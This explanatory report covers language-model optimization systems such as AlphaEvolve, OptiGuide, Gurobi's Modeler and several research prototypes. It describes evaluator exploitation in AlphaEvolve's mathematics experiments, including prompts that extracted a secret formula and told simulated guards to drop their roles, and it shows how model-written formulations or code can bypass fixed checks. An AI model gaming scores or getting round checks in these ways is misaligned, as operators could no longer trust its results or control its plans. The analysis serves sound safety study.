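| Time to score one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors at once |
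| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Scores | one | several |

An engineer using AlphaEvolve marks the start and end of each block of code that it may change. The code outside these blocks becomes the skeleton. The language model usually replies with edits, each giving the lines to find and their replacements. The commercial version also accepts programs with several files, and Google recommends at most 50 files and about 5,000 lines in total.

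Using several scores helps when a good program has to balance different aims, such as short routes and fast computation. Novikov and colleagues found that extra scores often improve the result even when only one score matters. They suggest that programs which do well on different measures tend to contain different ideas, giving the model a wider range to build on.

AlphaEvolve can also test programs in stages, so that a candidate reaches the long tests only after doing well on the short ones. A language model can grade qualities that are hard to calculate, such as simplicity, but then part of the score comes from a model that can make mistakes.

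The evolved program is often itself a search method. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), AlphaEvolve mostly wrote programs that had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore produce a program that searched millions of possibilities using little compute. However, the program is hard to understand, even though people can study the solution it finds.

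### Scheduling Google's data centres

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. The task resembles bin packing, with jobs as items and machines as bins, except that each job needs several resources. Suppose a machine has 8 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory free. A job that takes all 8 cores and only 4 gigabytes leaves 28 gigabytes that no other job can use, because every job also needs a processor. A better rule would put this job on a machine with less spare memory.

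Trying thousands of candidate rules on live machines would be slow and would put real computing jobs at risk, so a simulator has to score them. Rules that score well can then go into production. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025), reported that the new rule had been in production for over a year. By the company's own figures, it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Outsiders cannot check this figure without access to Google's data centres.

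Google DeepMind says that because the rule is readable code, people can interpret it, debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. If Borg put a job on an unsuitable machine, an engineer could calculate each machine's score and find the term that caused the choice. Romera-Paredes and colleagues make a similar argument for FunSearch, noting that neural networks typically need special hardware and are hard to check against a specification. The advantage of readable code shrinks as the evolved code grows to hundreds of lines.

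AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. The new circuit had to do exactly the same calculations as the old one, so engineers could check it much more strictly than a new scheduling rule, which is meant to make different decisions from the rule it replaces.

### The cloud service

Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and made it generally available on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The customer supplies a working program to start from and an evaluator. Google's servers generate new versions, and the customer's computers run them and send back the scores.

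According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a run produces 100 programs by default and 100,000 at most, and it can last up to seven days. Experiments created between 29 September and 25 October 2026 use Gemini 3.8 Flash unless the customer chooses another model, and later ones use Gemini 4 Argon.

Because the generated code runs on the customer's computers, the customer also has to contain it. Google Cloud tells customers to stop any program still running after 30 minutes and give it a very low score. Customers should also reject code that uses certain Python functions, such as "eval" and "exec", which can run text as a program. Before starting, they should feed the evaluator deliberately broken programs to check that it catches them. These precautions won't catch a program that uses ordinary arithmetic to get a high score for a useless plan, unless the customer tests for that.

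### Routing trucks in a Polish warehouse

The best-documented logistics case is a warehouse FM Logistic runs in Poland, which Klimowicz and Nawalgaria (2026) describe in *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale*. Klimowicz works for FM Logistic and Nawalgaria for Google, so all the results are company figures. The warehouse has more than 17,700 picking locations, and up to several dozen workers collect cartons on electric trucks. The company's existing program built each tour one step at a time, always choosing the option that looked best at that moment.

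This program became the starting point for AlphaEvolve. The evaluator ran each new version on a dataset of 60 tours, which covered just over an hour of work, and measured the average distance travelled per pick. It subtracted penalties when a program

- overloaded a truck,
- left out waiting orders,
- assigned the same box twice,
- served newer orders before older ones, or
- took too long to compute a plan.

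The winning program starts each tour in an area where many of the needed items are close together. It then filters out unsuitable orders with a quick test and calculates exact distances only for the best remaining orders. If it cannot fill a truck efficiently from one starting area, it returns those orders to the pool for a later tour.

FM Logistic reports a 10.4 percent improvement over its previous best program, and the new one is now in production at the Polish site. The company expects to save more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year at full scale. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria don't say whether the 10.4 percent was measured on the 60 tours that guided the search or on new ones. An hour of work is a small sample, and orders may differ in other seasons, so the gain in daily use could be higher or lower.

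A program can shorten its average distance by returning awkward orders to the pool, although somebody still has to collect them later. Suppose that collecting a distant carton adds 80 metres to the score and postponing it adds a penalty equal to 50 metres. The search would then favour programs that postpone it, unless the penalty were raised above 80 metres. In a solver's formulation, the engineer can instead require every order to be on a tour, so no saving in distance can justify leaving one out.

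Other customers have used the service for forecasting, according to statements collected by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius. Kinaxis, which sells supply-chain software, claims an improvement of more than 22 percent on key accuracy measures in early tests. The retailer Coolblue claims an improvement of over 5 percent in its demand forecasts. Coolblue's evaluator combined the first seven days with the full 28 and added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low. Without the penalty, a forecast that appeared more accurate could have left the company short of stock. None of these statements describes a program that exploited its evaluator, but companies are unlikely to report one in promotional material.

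### A rule in place of a plan

When an agent formulates the two-product plant's problem, the manager can check the resulting plan, 5 of A and 75 of B, before production starts. FM Logistic's program, however, makes new decisions throughout every shift, about orders that did not exist when the search ended. People can read its code and inspect a sample of its tours, but they cannot review all its later decisions in advance. A flaw may appear only in a situation that the evaluator never tested, and the program will then repeat the mistake whenever that situation occurs.

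The rule can still affect the world only through its interface with the rest of the software. In FunSearch's bin-packing program, the function receives the size of an item and the space in each bin, and it returns a number for each bin. However strange those numbers are, the skeleton puts the item into a bin. The function cannot refuse an item or order larger bins. This assumes that the function only calculates its numbers, although Python would let it do more. A reviewer can easily confirm this for a function of 20 lines, but not for a program of several thousand.

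With AlphaEvolve, the engineer places markers to set which parts of the program the language model can change. If the marked block only ranks possible tours, the fixed code around it can still prevent trucks from being overloaded. If the block also contains the capacity check, the model can rewrite or delete that check, leaving only the evaluator's penalty to discourage overloading.

### Why a search finds flaws in its own scoring

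A flawed evaluator gives high scores to some programs that don't do the job. A search can find such programs even if the language model never intends to cheat. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 happens to trigger the flaw. The chance that at least one of N candidates does so is

1 − 0.999ᴺ

which is 63 percent for 1,000 candidates and 99.8 percent for 6,000. The payment company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, according to the statement that Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote. Real candidates are not independent as this formula assumes, because each one builds on earlier programs. But that makes the problem worse once a flaw has appeared, since the loop shows high-scoring programs to the model as examples to improve on. Rewards based on a solver's answer create the same pressure during training, though there the shortcut would end up in the model's parameters, where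 nobody can read it.

The evaluator also has to use little compute, because it runs for every candidate. Such evaluators tend to be approximate, which makes them easier to exploit.

### Loopholes in the mathematics experiments

The best evidence that these systems can exploit flawed scoring comes from Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system used loopholes in the set-up instead of finding real solutions.

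Some loopholes arose because the evaluator tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the evaluator checks only whole numbers. The function x(x − 1) passes, since it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive at every other whole number, but at x = 0.5 it equals −0.25. If negative values improve the score, the search will tend to put them between the test points. Checking more points narrows the gaps, but closing them completely requires a mathematical proof that the condition also holds between the points.

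Georgiev and colleagues describe another case, in which AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identify a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 units for each correct answer. It could spend 1 unit to see the function's value at one point, or 10 units to put a simple question to a language model that knew the function. The game ended after five wrong answers. This setup was meant to encourage useful questions, such as whether the function was periodic, and early programs did ask them.

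Scoring one program meant playing the game with about a hundred hidden functions and asking several questions about each, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model to answer them. They had told this model never to reveal the function, but certain wordings made it repeat the formula. The highest-scoring programs were soon the ones that got it to do this fastest. These programs earned the reward without working anything out, and the charge of 10 units per question was small by comparison.

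To repair the evaluator, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no" as a reply and replaced anything else with "yes". Each reply then carried at most one bit of information, so it could no longer contain a formula. Picking out one function from 1,000 equally likely ones would take at least ten such replies. The repaired game worked better, and the evolved programs beat others that could not question a model. But the cheap model often answered incorrectly, especially about complicated functions, and the programs remained less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

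### When a correct answer scores too low

Unreliable answers caused a different problem in an experiment with a logic puzzle. Cheap language models played three guards, who tell the truth or lie according to fixed rules. The evolved program had to question them to find a prize of $110. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee the prize if the guards follow their rules, but this strategy earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood complicated questions.

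The search next produced simpler wording, which raised the average to $94. The final program used manipulation: it told the guard models to drop their roles and tell the truth, and it scored the full $110. It would be useless against guards who kept to the rules, yet the evaluator ranked it above the correct solution.

Text that the language model generated during the run included explicit proposals to attack the simulation instead of solving the puzzle. This is stronger evidence of deliberate gaming than anything in the studies of formulation repair, but it comes from a single experiment with an artificial puzzle, and the researchers had asked for the highest average winnings. Georgiev and colleagues do not describe a fix. One option would be to have an ordinary program work out the guards' answers, but the questions would then have to be in a formal language the program can read.

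In both games, the evolved program could send free text to another language model, and the exploit relied on that text. FunSearch's bin-packing function can't do this because it can only return numbers, but a planning program that negotiates with suppliers by e-mail could. The exploits stayed inside the experiments, unlike the unauthorized acts of some general agents.

### Guards built in from the start

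For other problems, Georgiev and colleagues anticipated errors and shortcuts and designed the scoring to prevent them:

| Task | What could go wrong | Guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance | a program crowds some points together or moves them very far apart, so that distances look almost equal | fix the polygon's overall size and divide the error by the square of its shortest side |
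| Arrange cylinders of equal width so that each touches all the others | almost parallel cylinders take advantage of rounding errors | count contacts only inside a cube with sides of 100 |
| Place points so that they contain no convex polygon of a given size | points nearly coincide or lie nearly in line, so that rounding decides the result | give such arrangements a score of minus infinity |
| Find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns | the object passes through a wall between two tested positions | allow only tiny movements and check which parts stay inside throughout |

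In the polygon problem, halving the shortest side now multiplies the error by four, so crowding the points together no longer improves the score. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at an equal distance from it, but found none in which every corner has four. Without this change to the scoring, it might have reported a false success.

Each guard deals with a shortcut or error that someone foresaw. Mathematicians have an advantage because their problems have exact definitions, so they can check the winning solution as strictly as they like. This final check can be far slower than the tests used during the search because it covers only one solution. A logistics company can also check its winning program slowly and carefully, but it has no exact definition of a good tour to check against.

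### Good scores on too few tests

An evaluator with no loopholes can still mislead a search if it tests only some of the cases that matter. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which rectangular tiles must cover an n × n grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. They prompted it for a method that uses as few tiles as possible for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect-square values of n, such as 36.

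AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for every size n that is a perfect square. When the researchers ran one such program on other sizes, its tilings were only sometimes optimal. The written instruction to cover every n made little difference because it did not affect the scores. One fix is to test other sizes too, which Georgiev and colleagues suggest as a next experiment. The same problem would arise if a warehouse rule meant to work all year were tested on a single hour.

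Work on open versions of these systems suggests that such overfitting is common. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, from four freely available systems: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. The tasks were six mathematical problems and ten problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. AtCoder's contests have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which decide the final ranking.

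Pelleriti and colleagues ran the programs with the best public scores on the private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of their scored problems. In one contest, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved. The comparison covers only 30 pairs of runs and problems, so if each system had an equal share, 30 percent would be two or three problems. The results show that a program can get worse on the private tests while its public score rises, but the sample is too small to rank the systems.

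The same study casts some doubt on how often these searches invent new algorithms. The most common type of edit changed numerical settings, while edits to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score. About 30 percent of the lines added during a search were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. A company might get some of the same gain by tuning the numbers in its existing program, and reviewers would then have less new code to read.

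Private tests are the standard remedy for overfitting, and a company could set aside several weeks of orders that the search never sees. But if engineers repeat the search until the private score looks good, the private tests also guide the search and lose their value. Private tests also can't reveal a missing penalty. If FM Logistic had forgotten the limit on truck loads, overloaded trucks would also have passed a test on new orders with the same evaluator.

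Finding such omissions takes expert time. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until the search produced valid solutions. Both accounts can be true because a first evaluator can be quick to write, while its omissions often show up only when a high-scoring program exploits them.

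## Where are these systems used, and who carries out their plans?

Google's job scheduler and FM Logistic's picking program, both products of AlphaEvolve, run all day without anyone approving each decision. In the best-documented cases, agents that write or change formulations work under closer supervision. Microsoft uses one in its own supply chain, and Gurobi offers one to its customers. Three more are prototypes that researchers tried on school timetables, airline seats and factory schedules. Their published tests stop before any plan is carried out.

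### Microsoft's planners ask "what if?"

Microsoft regularly decides which servers to send to which data centres. Its engineers wrote a formulation for this, and a solver uses it to choose a supplier, a delivery date and a place on the floor for each group of servers so that the total cost is as low as possible. The planners who receive the result know the business but often don't know the mathematics. When they had a question about a decision, getting an answer used to take several rounds with the engineers and could cause days of delay.

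Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, presented OptiGuide, which lets planners ask such questions in ordinary language. Their example is a company that buys coffee beans from three suppliers, roasts them in two roasteries and sells them in three shops. A user asks what would happen if supplier 1 could no longer ship to roastery 2. OptiGuide then works in five steps:

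1. It adds sample questions with their code answers to the request, along with a guide to functions that engineers have written.
2. The language model writes the code. Here it needs one new constraint, x₁₂ = 0, where x₁₂ is the number of units that supplier 1 sends to roastery 2.
3. A safeguard checks the code. If it finds a mistake, it asks for a correction or stops.
4. The solver solves the changed formulation.
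5. The language model compares the new plan with the old one in plain words.

Adding a constraint can never lower the minimum cost, because any plan that satisfies the longer list of constraints was already allowed. So a planner who reads that a ban would save money knows there is an error. But no such simple test would reveal that the model had raised demand by 1 percent when the planner asked for 10 percent.

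OptiGuide with GPT-4 averaged 93 percent accuracy over five test scenarios. By 2025 Microsoft had put this approach into production, according to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025). The production version also used GPT-4, reached about 90 percent accuracy and handled only the most common what-if questions. At that accuracy, a planner who asks ten questions has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if errors are independent.

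Wrong answers do limited damage because Microsoft uses the modified plan only for comparison with the existing one. Planners confirm that the real plan meets the company's needs and make sure it is carried out. A wrong answer could still mislead them, for example about the cost of moving a delivery forward by a week.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe the planners' use of the tools as "without human-in-the-loop", but the planners are still involved, and it is the engineers and data scientists who no longer take part. Leaving them out saves days of waiting, but they are the people most likely to notice that the model has changed the wrong constraint.

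They also describe a planner who learns that a winter storm has closed a factory for seven days and asks for a new plan that avoids the factory. The modified plan would replace the one in use, so a modelling error would matter much more. Their two examples from Microsoft don't involve replacing a plan. One covers what-if questions, and in the other a language model writes an e-mail explaining how forecast demand for servers has changed.

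They had only begun to explore formulations written from scratch. In their experience, language models could handle simple supply chains but not complex industrial ones, and nobody had adequate tools for validating a complete formulation. The OR-License results suggest that agents have improved a lot since then.

### Gurobi's Modeler starts with a specification

The Intelligence Hub from Gurobi (2026) is a web service with three agents. Gurobot answers support questions and has been generally available since June 2025. Modeler turns a business problem into a working program and has been generally available since October 2026. Explainer analyses formulations that users upload and is still experimental.

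Modeler asks one question at a time, usually with a numbered list of common answers. After each reply it updates a written specification with seven parts: an overview, the objective, the constraints, the input data, the output, test scenarios, and a list of what the program leaves out. The specification describes the business problem in ordinary language, so a user can correct it without reading equations.

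Modeler next writes the program and a separate set of tests, one for each scenario. It runs the tests and revises the program until they all pass. If it finds a contradiction it can't resolve between the specification, the program and the tests, it stops and asks the user which is right.

For the two-product plant, the specification might list the emission cap as constraint C3 and include a scenario in which the best profit is 1,650. A program that omitted the cap would return 1,800 and fail the test. But if the user never mentioned the cap, all three files would omit it and every test could pass. GPT-5.4's own checks failed in much the same way in the 3D-printing task. Modeler's advantage is that the user can read the rules and scenarios before relying on the program, and the list of exclusions may remind them of something they forgot.

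The specification can also cause an error. When a user uploads an existing project for checking, Modeler treats the specification as correct and changes the program wherever the two differ. If an engineer had added the emission cap to the plant's program but never updated the specification, Modeler could remove the cap by following this rule literally.

### The code leaves the sandbox

Modeler tests its programs in a new isolated environment that Gurobi creates for each chat. The code has no internet access and can't install packages beyond the six that Gurobi supplies. It can use two virtual processors, 8 gigabytes of memory and at most 60 seconds of solver time per command. Users without a qualifying licence can solve problems with up to 2,000 variables and 2,000 constraints.

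These limits suit small tests better than industrial problems like the largest ones in OR-License. A company with a problem of that size would have to run the program outside the chat, on its own computers and under its own licence, where Gurobi's limits no longer apply. The program can then use whatever data and network connections the company gives it.

Gurobi tells users to verify all of Modeler's output independently before relying on it, but some of those users may be the non-experts Modeler is meant to help.

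An experimental connection lets a programming agent such as Claude Code consult Modeler directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI assistants call outside tools. The connecting software runs in a container that can read only one folder chosen by the user, and it writes the finished program into the user's working folder, where the programming agent can open and edit it. If that agent also has permission to run programs and send orders, no person needs to handle the plan before it takes effect. Gurobi does not describe such a use, but its restrictions on the container would not prevent it, because they don't apply to the programming agent.

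### Explainer proposes a repair, and the user decides

Explainer helps users repair infeasible formulations, the task that ORLoopBench set for agents. It can run a Gurobi procedure called FeasRelax, which computes the smallest changes that would make a plan possible. The answer depends on how one measures "smallest". Take the earlier factory that promised its two customers 10 units more than the 100 it can make:

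| What FeasRelax minimizes | Repair |
| --- | --- |
| Number of limits changed | change one of the three limits by 10 |
| Total change | divide the 10 units among the limits in any way |
| Sum of the squared changes | cut each order by 3⅓ and raise capacity by 3⅓ |

These calculations don't show whether the factory can make more than 100 units, so Explainer prompts users to specify which limits can change. According to Gurobi, stock targets and staffing preferences often can, while physical laws and safety limits cannot. Users can also restrict the repair to certain constraints, and they review the proposed changes before applying them. Users therefore decide whether to change the formulation, whereas the ORLoopBench agents edited it themselves.

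### Simulated principals choose school start times

Researchers used interactive spreadsheets to help San Francisco's school district redesign its start times, after a similar attempt in Boston failed because the people affected felt excluded. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested whether a language model could do this work through conversation.

They reduced the problem to 10 schools with 5,857 students and three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, which allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. No real parents or principals took part. Language models played 436 stakeholders, each of whom rated a schedule by

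U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

where the weights w add up to 1. The value of f₁ is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on when the stakeholder's own school starts. The value of f₂ is 1 if the number of students starting at the same time stays within a limit, which stands in for the cost of buses. The value of f₃ is 1 if the average change from the current times stays within another limit.

Suppose a parent wants a certain start time, few buses and little change across the district, and these wishes have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A schedule that meets only the first two scores 0.8. If another schedule would score 1, the conversation counts as a failure, because success means reaching the highest possible score. Half the stakeholders spoke vaguely ("mornings are hard for families") and half gave precise targets. Half could learn only whether a schedule was the best possible for them, while the others could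 also learn which of their wishes it met.

Drossman and colleagues compared four designs, all using GPT-4.1:

| Design | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| General chatbot that writes its own Python code | 31.4% |
| Agent that writes code, with a description of the problem and a basic formulation | 50.2% |
| The same, with solver results turned into readable schedules | 54.8% |
| Agent with four fixed functions and no free code | 65.1% |

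The four functions let the agent fix or forbid a school's start time, change the balance between the two district-wide goals, set a limit on either goal, and undo an earlier constraint. They do not let it drop the rule that every school must have a start time. An agent that could write code offered to leave some schools without a start time, and when the simulated principal agreed, it exempted a school called McCoppin from the rule. A principal who cannot read the code has no way to see how this affects the schedule.

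Conversation also helped. The agent with fixed functions succeeded in only 16.7 percent of cases when it had a single exchange, and in 26.3 percent when the stakeholder tried to explain everything at once. Drossman and colleagues attribute the difference to preferences that people discover only when they see a proposal. Part of the difference may come from having more attempts. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns, the stakeholder had a tool for checking whether a schedule was the best possible, and the researchers counted the best schedule found at any point. Real parents have no such tool, so their success rate would probably be lower than 65 percent.

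The advantage of fixed functions shrank with GPT-5, a newer model. The general chatbot succeeded in 44.7 percent of conversations, and the agent with fixed functions succeeded in 63.3 percent. However, the chatbot often tried schedules one by one, which works for 10 schools but not for hundreds.

Each conversation also served only one person. A real district has to reconcile what many principals and parents want, and a principal has no authority to give up another school's start time. Even a perfect agent of this kind could only produce a proposal for the district to consider.

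### Singapore Airlines tests a planner on simulated passengers

*Large-Scale Optimization Model Auto-Formulation* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents LEAN-LLM-OPT, a system designed for problems whose data are stored in separate files. It divides the work among three language-model agents. The first identifies the type of problem, the second uses a similar solved example to write step-by-step instructions, and the third follows them to produce the formulation. Tools fetch the data, so the model does not have to copy long tables. On 101 problems of this kind, GPT-4.1 alone reached the correct optimal value in 14.9 percent of cases, compared with 85.1 percent when used within LEAN-LLM-OPT.

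People also compared each formulation with the reference. Of LEAN-LLM-OPT's 86 correct values, 84 came from matching formulations. For ORLM, the model trained on invented problems, only 20 of 33 did. Some of the formulations that didn't match may have been valid alternatives.

The industrial case concerns Singapore Airlines' flights between Singapore, Hong Kong and Manila. The task is to choose how many cheap and flexible tickets to sell on each flight, within the limits of what customers would buy. For example, a simplified market might have 1,000 customers and one ticket, which is a quarter as attractive as not flying. If x customers buy and x₀ do not, the formulation requires x ≤ 0.25x₀. Since x + x₀ = 1,000, at most 200 tickets can be sold. An agent that left out this constraint could plan to sell more tickets than customers would buy, up to the plane's capacity.

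LEAN-LLM-OPT with GPT-4.1 formulated 14 of 15 ticket problems correctly. On another 21 problems, which also required choosing the flights, its accuracy was 92.1 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for Gemini 3 Pro given one solved example. For each problem size, LEAN-LLM-OPT's plans earned on average at most 14 percent less revenue than the best possible. These averages count plans that failed completely as earning nothing, although an airline would notice such failures.

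The requests were unusually helpful. Liang and colleagues print one that includes the type of formulation, the capacity each ticket uses and a requirement for equal numbers of arrivals and departures at each airport. It also calls for the best nine flights, which contradicts that requirement, because every flight begins or ends in Singapore and a balanced schedule must therefore have an even number. A human modeller would probably mention the conflict to the airline. The reference formulation avoids it by treating nine as a maximum, so the plan can include at most eight flights.

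All the bookings came from a simulator trained on the airline's real sales. The case study reports no live use, so it shows that the system can write this type of formulation from realistic data, but not how much an airline would earn with it.

### EvoOpt-LLM edits factory schedules

Factories often need to add a rule to a formulation they already use. In *EvoOpt-LLM*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to add such rules, write new formulations and remove unnecessary variables.

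After training on 3,000 examples, the model wrote a complete program from scratch for 91 percent of requests, but only 26.37 percent of those programs gave the right answer, so about 24 of every 100 requests produced a correct program.

To add a rule, the model reads the existing formulation and a description of the change. For a shortage of workers, it should add

Σ rₘyₘₜ ≤ Rₜ

where rₘ is the number of workers machine m needs, yₘₜ is 1 if the machine runs in period t and 0 otherwise, and Rₜ is the number of workers available. If three machines need two, three and four workers and only six are available, the new constraint stops the solver from running the last two together. He and colleagues support this part with examples and no success rate, and they say the output still needs a little processing before it can run.

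They also say that the model keeps all the old constraints. This protects existing rules but conflicts with two of the changes they want to support, splitting a delivery and interrupting production. If the old formulation requires each order to leave in one shipment, no added constraint can permit two, so somebody has to remove or rewrite the old rule.

Removing variables carries a different risk, which is that the solver may report an inferior plan as optimal. The model predicts which variables will be zero in the best plan and fixes them there to reduce the solver's work. If it wrongly fixed product A at zero in the two-product plant, the solver would report 80 units of B as the optimal plan, with a profit of 1,600, which is 50 below the true maximum. The model's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of removed variables that were safe to remove) with recall (the share of safe ones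 that the model found), peaked at about 0.56. At that score, precision could be as low as 39 percent. For files longer than 1,500 lines, the score fell almost to zero, so the method fails on large problems, where reducing the solver's work would help most.

### Plans that take effect without approval

Like the two AlphaEvolve programs, some optimization systems act without a person approving each plan. Drossman and colleagues cite ride-hailing at Lyft and robotic picking in Amazon's warehouses as largely automated, but note that teams of people first had to work out what to optimize.

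None of the five systems in the table has a language model that both writes the formulation and carries out the resulting plan. Such a setup may still exist. The five include no power grid or factory control system, and a customer who downloads a program from Modeler can connect it to any equipment the company allows.

| System and status | Who writes the formulation | Where the code runs | Who checks the plan | Who carries it out |
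| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OptiGuide and its successor at Microsoft (in-house production) | engineers; the model changes it for each question | Microsoft's solver and database | planners | planners oversee the real plan; what-if plans are only for comparison |
| Gurobi's Modeler (commercial product) | the model, from a specification developed with the user | Gurobi's sandbox, then the user's computers | tests written by the model, then the user | the user's organization |
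| San Francisco school agent (prototype) | researchers; the model adjusts it through four functions | the researchers' software | simulated stakeholders | nobody |
| LEAN-LLM-OPT (prototype) | three language-model agents | the researchers' software | researchers, against reference answers | nobody |
| EvoOpt-LLM (prototype) | the model, from scratch or by editing an existing formulation | the researchers' server and separate solvers | researchers, against reference answers | nobody |

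## Does a solver's closed action menu still limit the system when a language model writes the problem?

In OptiGuide, Modeler and the other systems that combine a language model with a solver, the solver still sets only the variables in the formulation it receives. Whether this limits the whole system depends on who writes the list of variables, what else that writer can do, and which plans the executor (the person or control system that carries out the plan) will accept. The set argument that follows is this reference's own analysis.

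### From one formulation to many

Take the two-product plant and call its original formulation F. Let S(F) be the set of all plans that satisfy F. If the plant makes only whole units, S(F) contains exactly 1,396 plans, including the idle plant and the best plan, 5 of A and 75 of B. The solver returns one of them:

x ∈ S(F)

Someone could print all 1,396 plans before the solver starts, and nothing that happens during the search would add another.

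Now suppose a language model may choose the formulation from some collection M. The plan can then come from the set of any formulation in M, so it lies in their union:

x ∈ U, where U = ⋃ S(F) over all F in M

U can be enormous. Suppose the plant could never carry out a plan to make 500 units of A and none of B. If a formulation's only constraints are A = 500 and B = 0, that plan is the only feasible one, so the solver returns it and proves it optimal. A model that can write any constraints can get the solver to return any list of numbers the model can write down, so the solver no longer rules out any plan, even though it still satisfies the constraints in each formulation.

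Designers can keep U small by restricting M. The San Francisco school agent with four fixed functions could adjust the formulation but could not drop the rule that every school needs a start time, so it could reach only schedules among the original 59,049.

Many harnesses also let the model run general code. Let G be the set of actions that this code can take directly, such as changing a file or sending a message. The system can then take any action in

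U ∪ G

and the solver plays no part in the actions in G.

The executor can restore a limit. Let E be the set of plans it accepts, and suppose that the plant's control system takes exactly two whole numbers and checks them against the machine time, the labour and the emission cap. A plan takes effect only if

x ∈ U ∩ E

which can never be larger than E. In this case E contains the same 1,396 plans as before. However strange the formulation was, the machines receive one of those plans or none.

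When engineers wrote the formulation, their constraints both defined the solver's menu and served as the test for the finished plan, so few companies had a reason to write them down twice. A company that now lets a model write the formulation and keeps no separate check loses both protections.

The argument shows only what is possible, not how likely it is. A model asked to plan a week's production will usually write ordinary constraints. The bound also depends on E staying fixed, which requires a check that the model cannot change or get around by persuasion.

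### The plant starts to trade

Suppose that the plant can buy emission permits at a price of 2, each allowing one more unit of emissions. The model adds a variable p for the number of permits:

- maximize 30A + 20B − 2p
- 2A + B ≤ 100 (machine time)
- A + B ≤ 80 (labour)
- 3A + B − p ≤ 90 (emission cap with permits)
- A, B and p are 0 or more

The best plan is now A = 20, B = 60 and p = 30. The products earn 1,800 and the permits cost 60, leaving a profit of 1,740, which is 90 more than before. Multiplying the machine constraint by 6, the labour constraint by 12 and the emission constraint by 2, then adding the results, gives 30A + 20B − 2p ≤ 600 + 960 + 180 = 1,740, which confirms that no plan can earn more.

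The solver's plan includes buying permits because an extra unit of allowance is worth 5 to the plant and costs only 2. Purchases stop at 30 because the plan then uses all the machine time as well as all the labour. The solver program is unchanged, but the system now proposes trades in a market.

The outcome depends on the executor. The control system with the fixed check rejects the plan because 20 of A and 60 of B emit 120, which exceeds its cap of 90. An executor with access to a broker's ordering system buys the permits and starts production. A third kind of executor might read A and B but not p, and rely on the formulation to handle emissions. The plant would then exceed its cap without holding any permits, just as it would if the model had omitted the cap.

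The language model also supplies the input data, including the permit price. If permits really cost 6, the same plan earns only 1,620, which is 30 less than the plant would make without trading.

One more variable can turn a production plan into mostly permit trading. If the model lets the plant buy up to 10,000 permits at 2 each and sell them at 3, the best plan buys all 10,000 and sells 9,970. The calculated profit is 11,710, of which only 1,800 comes from the products. Such a price gap is probably an error or an old quotation, but the solver cannot detect that.

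An engineer could add the same variables, and companies do include purchases in their formulations. But an engineer who wants the plant to trade normally has to ask who may place the orders and how much they may spend. A language model can add p in one line while planning an ordinary week, and those questions may never come up.

### A harmful plan can pass every check

The fixed check limits how bad a plan can be, but an accepted plan can still be a bad one. If h(x) measures the harm that plan x does, the most harm a single plan can do is the largest value of h(x) over all x in E. In the plant, the idle plan passes every check because the control system has no minimum. If a model sends that plan, the company loses 1,650 in profit and any waiting customers are let down.

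A company can work out this worst case before it connects a language model, since E does not depend on who writes the formulation. The worst case is mild for the plant, but in an electricity network a plan of the usual type may cut off a hospital, so fixing the type of plan does not by itself keep the harm small.

Plans that are each acceptable can also cause harm in combination. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of navigation apps, which can slow down traffic by finding the best route for each driver separately. This effect is called Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, so everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

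The town then opens a very short link that lets drivers use both narrow roads. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, so every driver saves time by choosing it over a wide one. All 4,000 drivers end up taking both narrow roads, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. If one driver switched to a wide road, that driver's trip would take 85 minutes. Each route is valid and the fastest available to its driver, so a program that checks the routes one at a time will find nothing wrong.

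### Code can act without the solver

If the agent runs its Python code on a computer that can reach the plant's purchasing software, the code can order permits even if the formulation has no variable for them. It can also bypass the solver by writing its own plan into the file that the control system reads.

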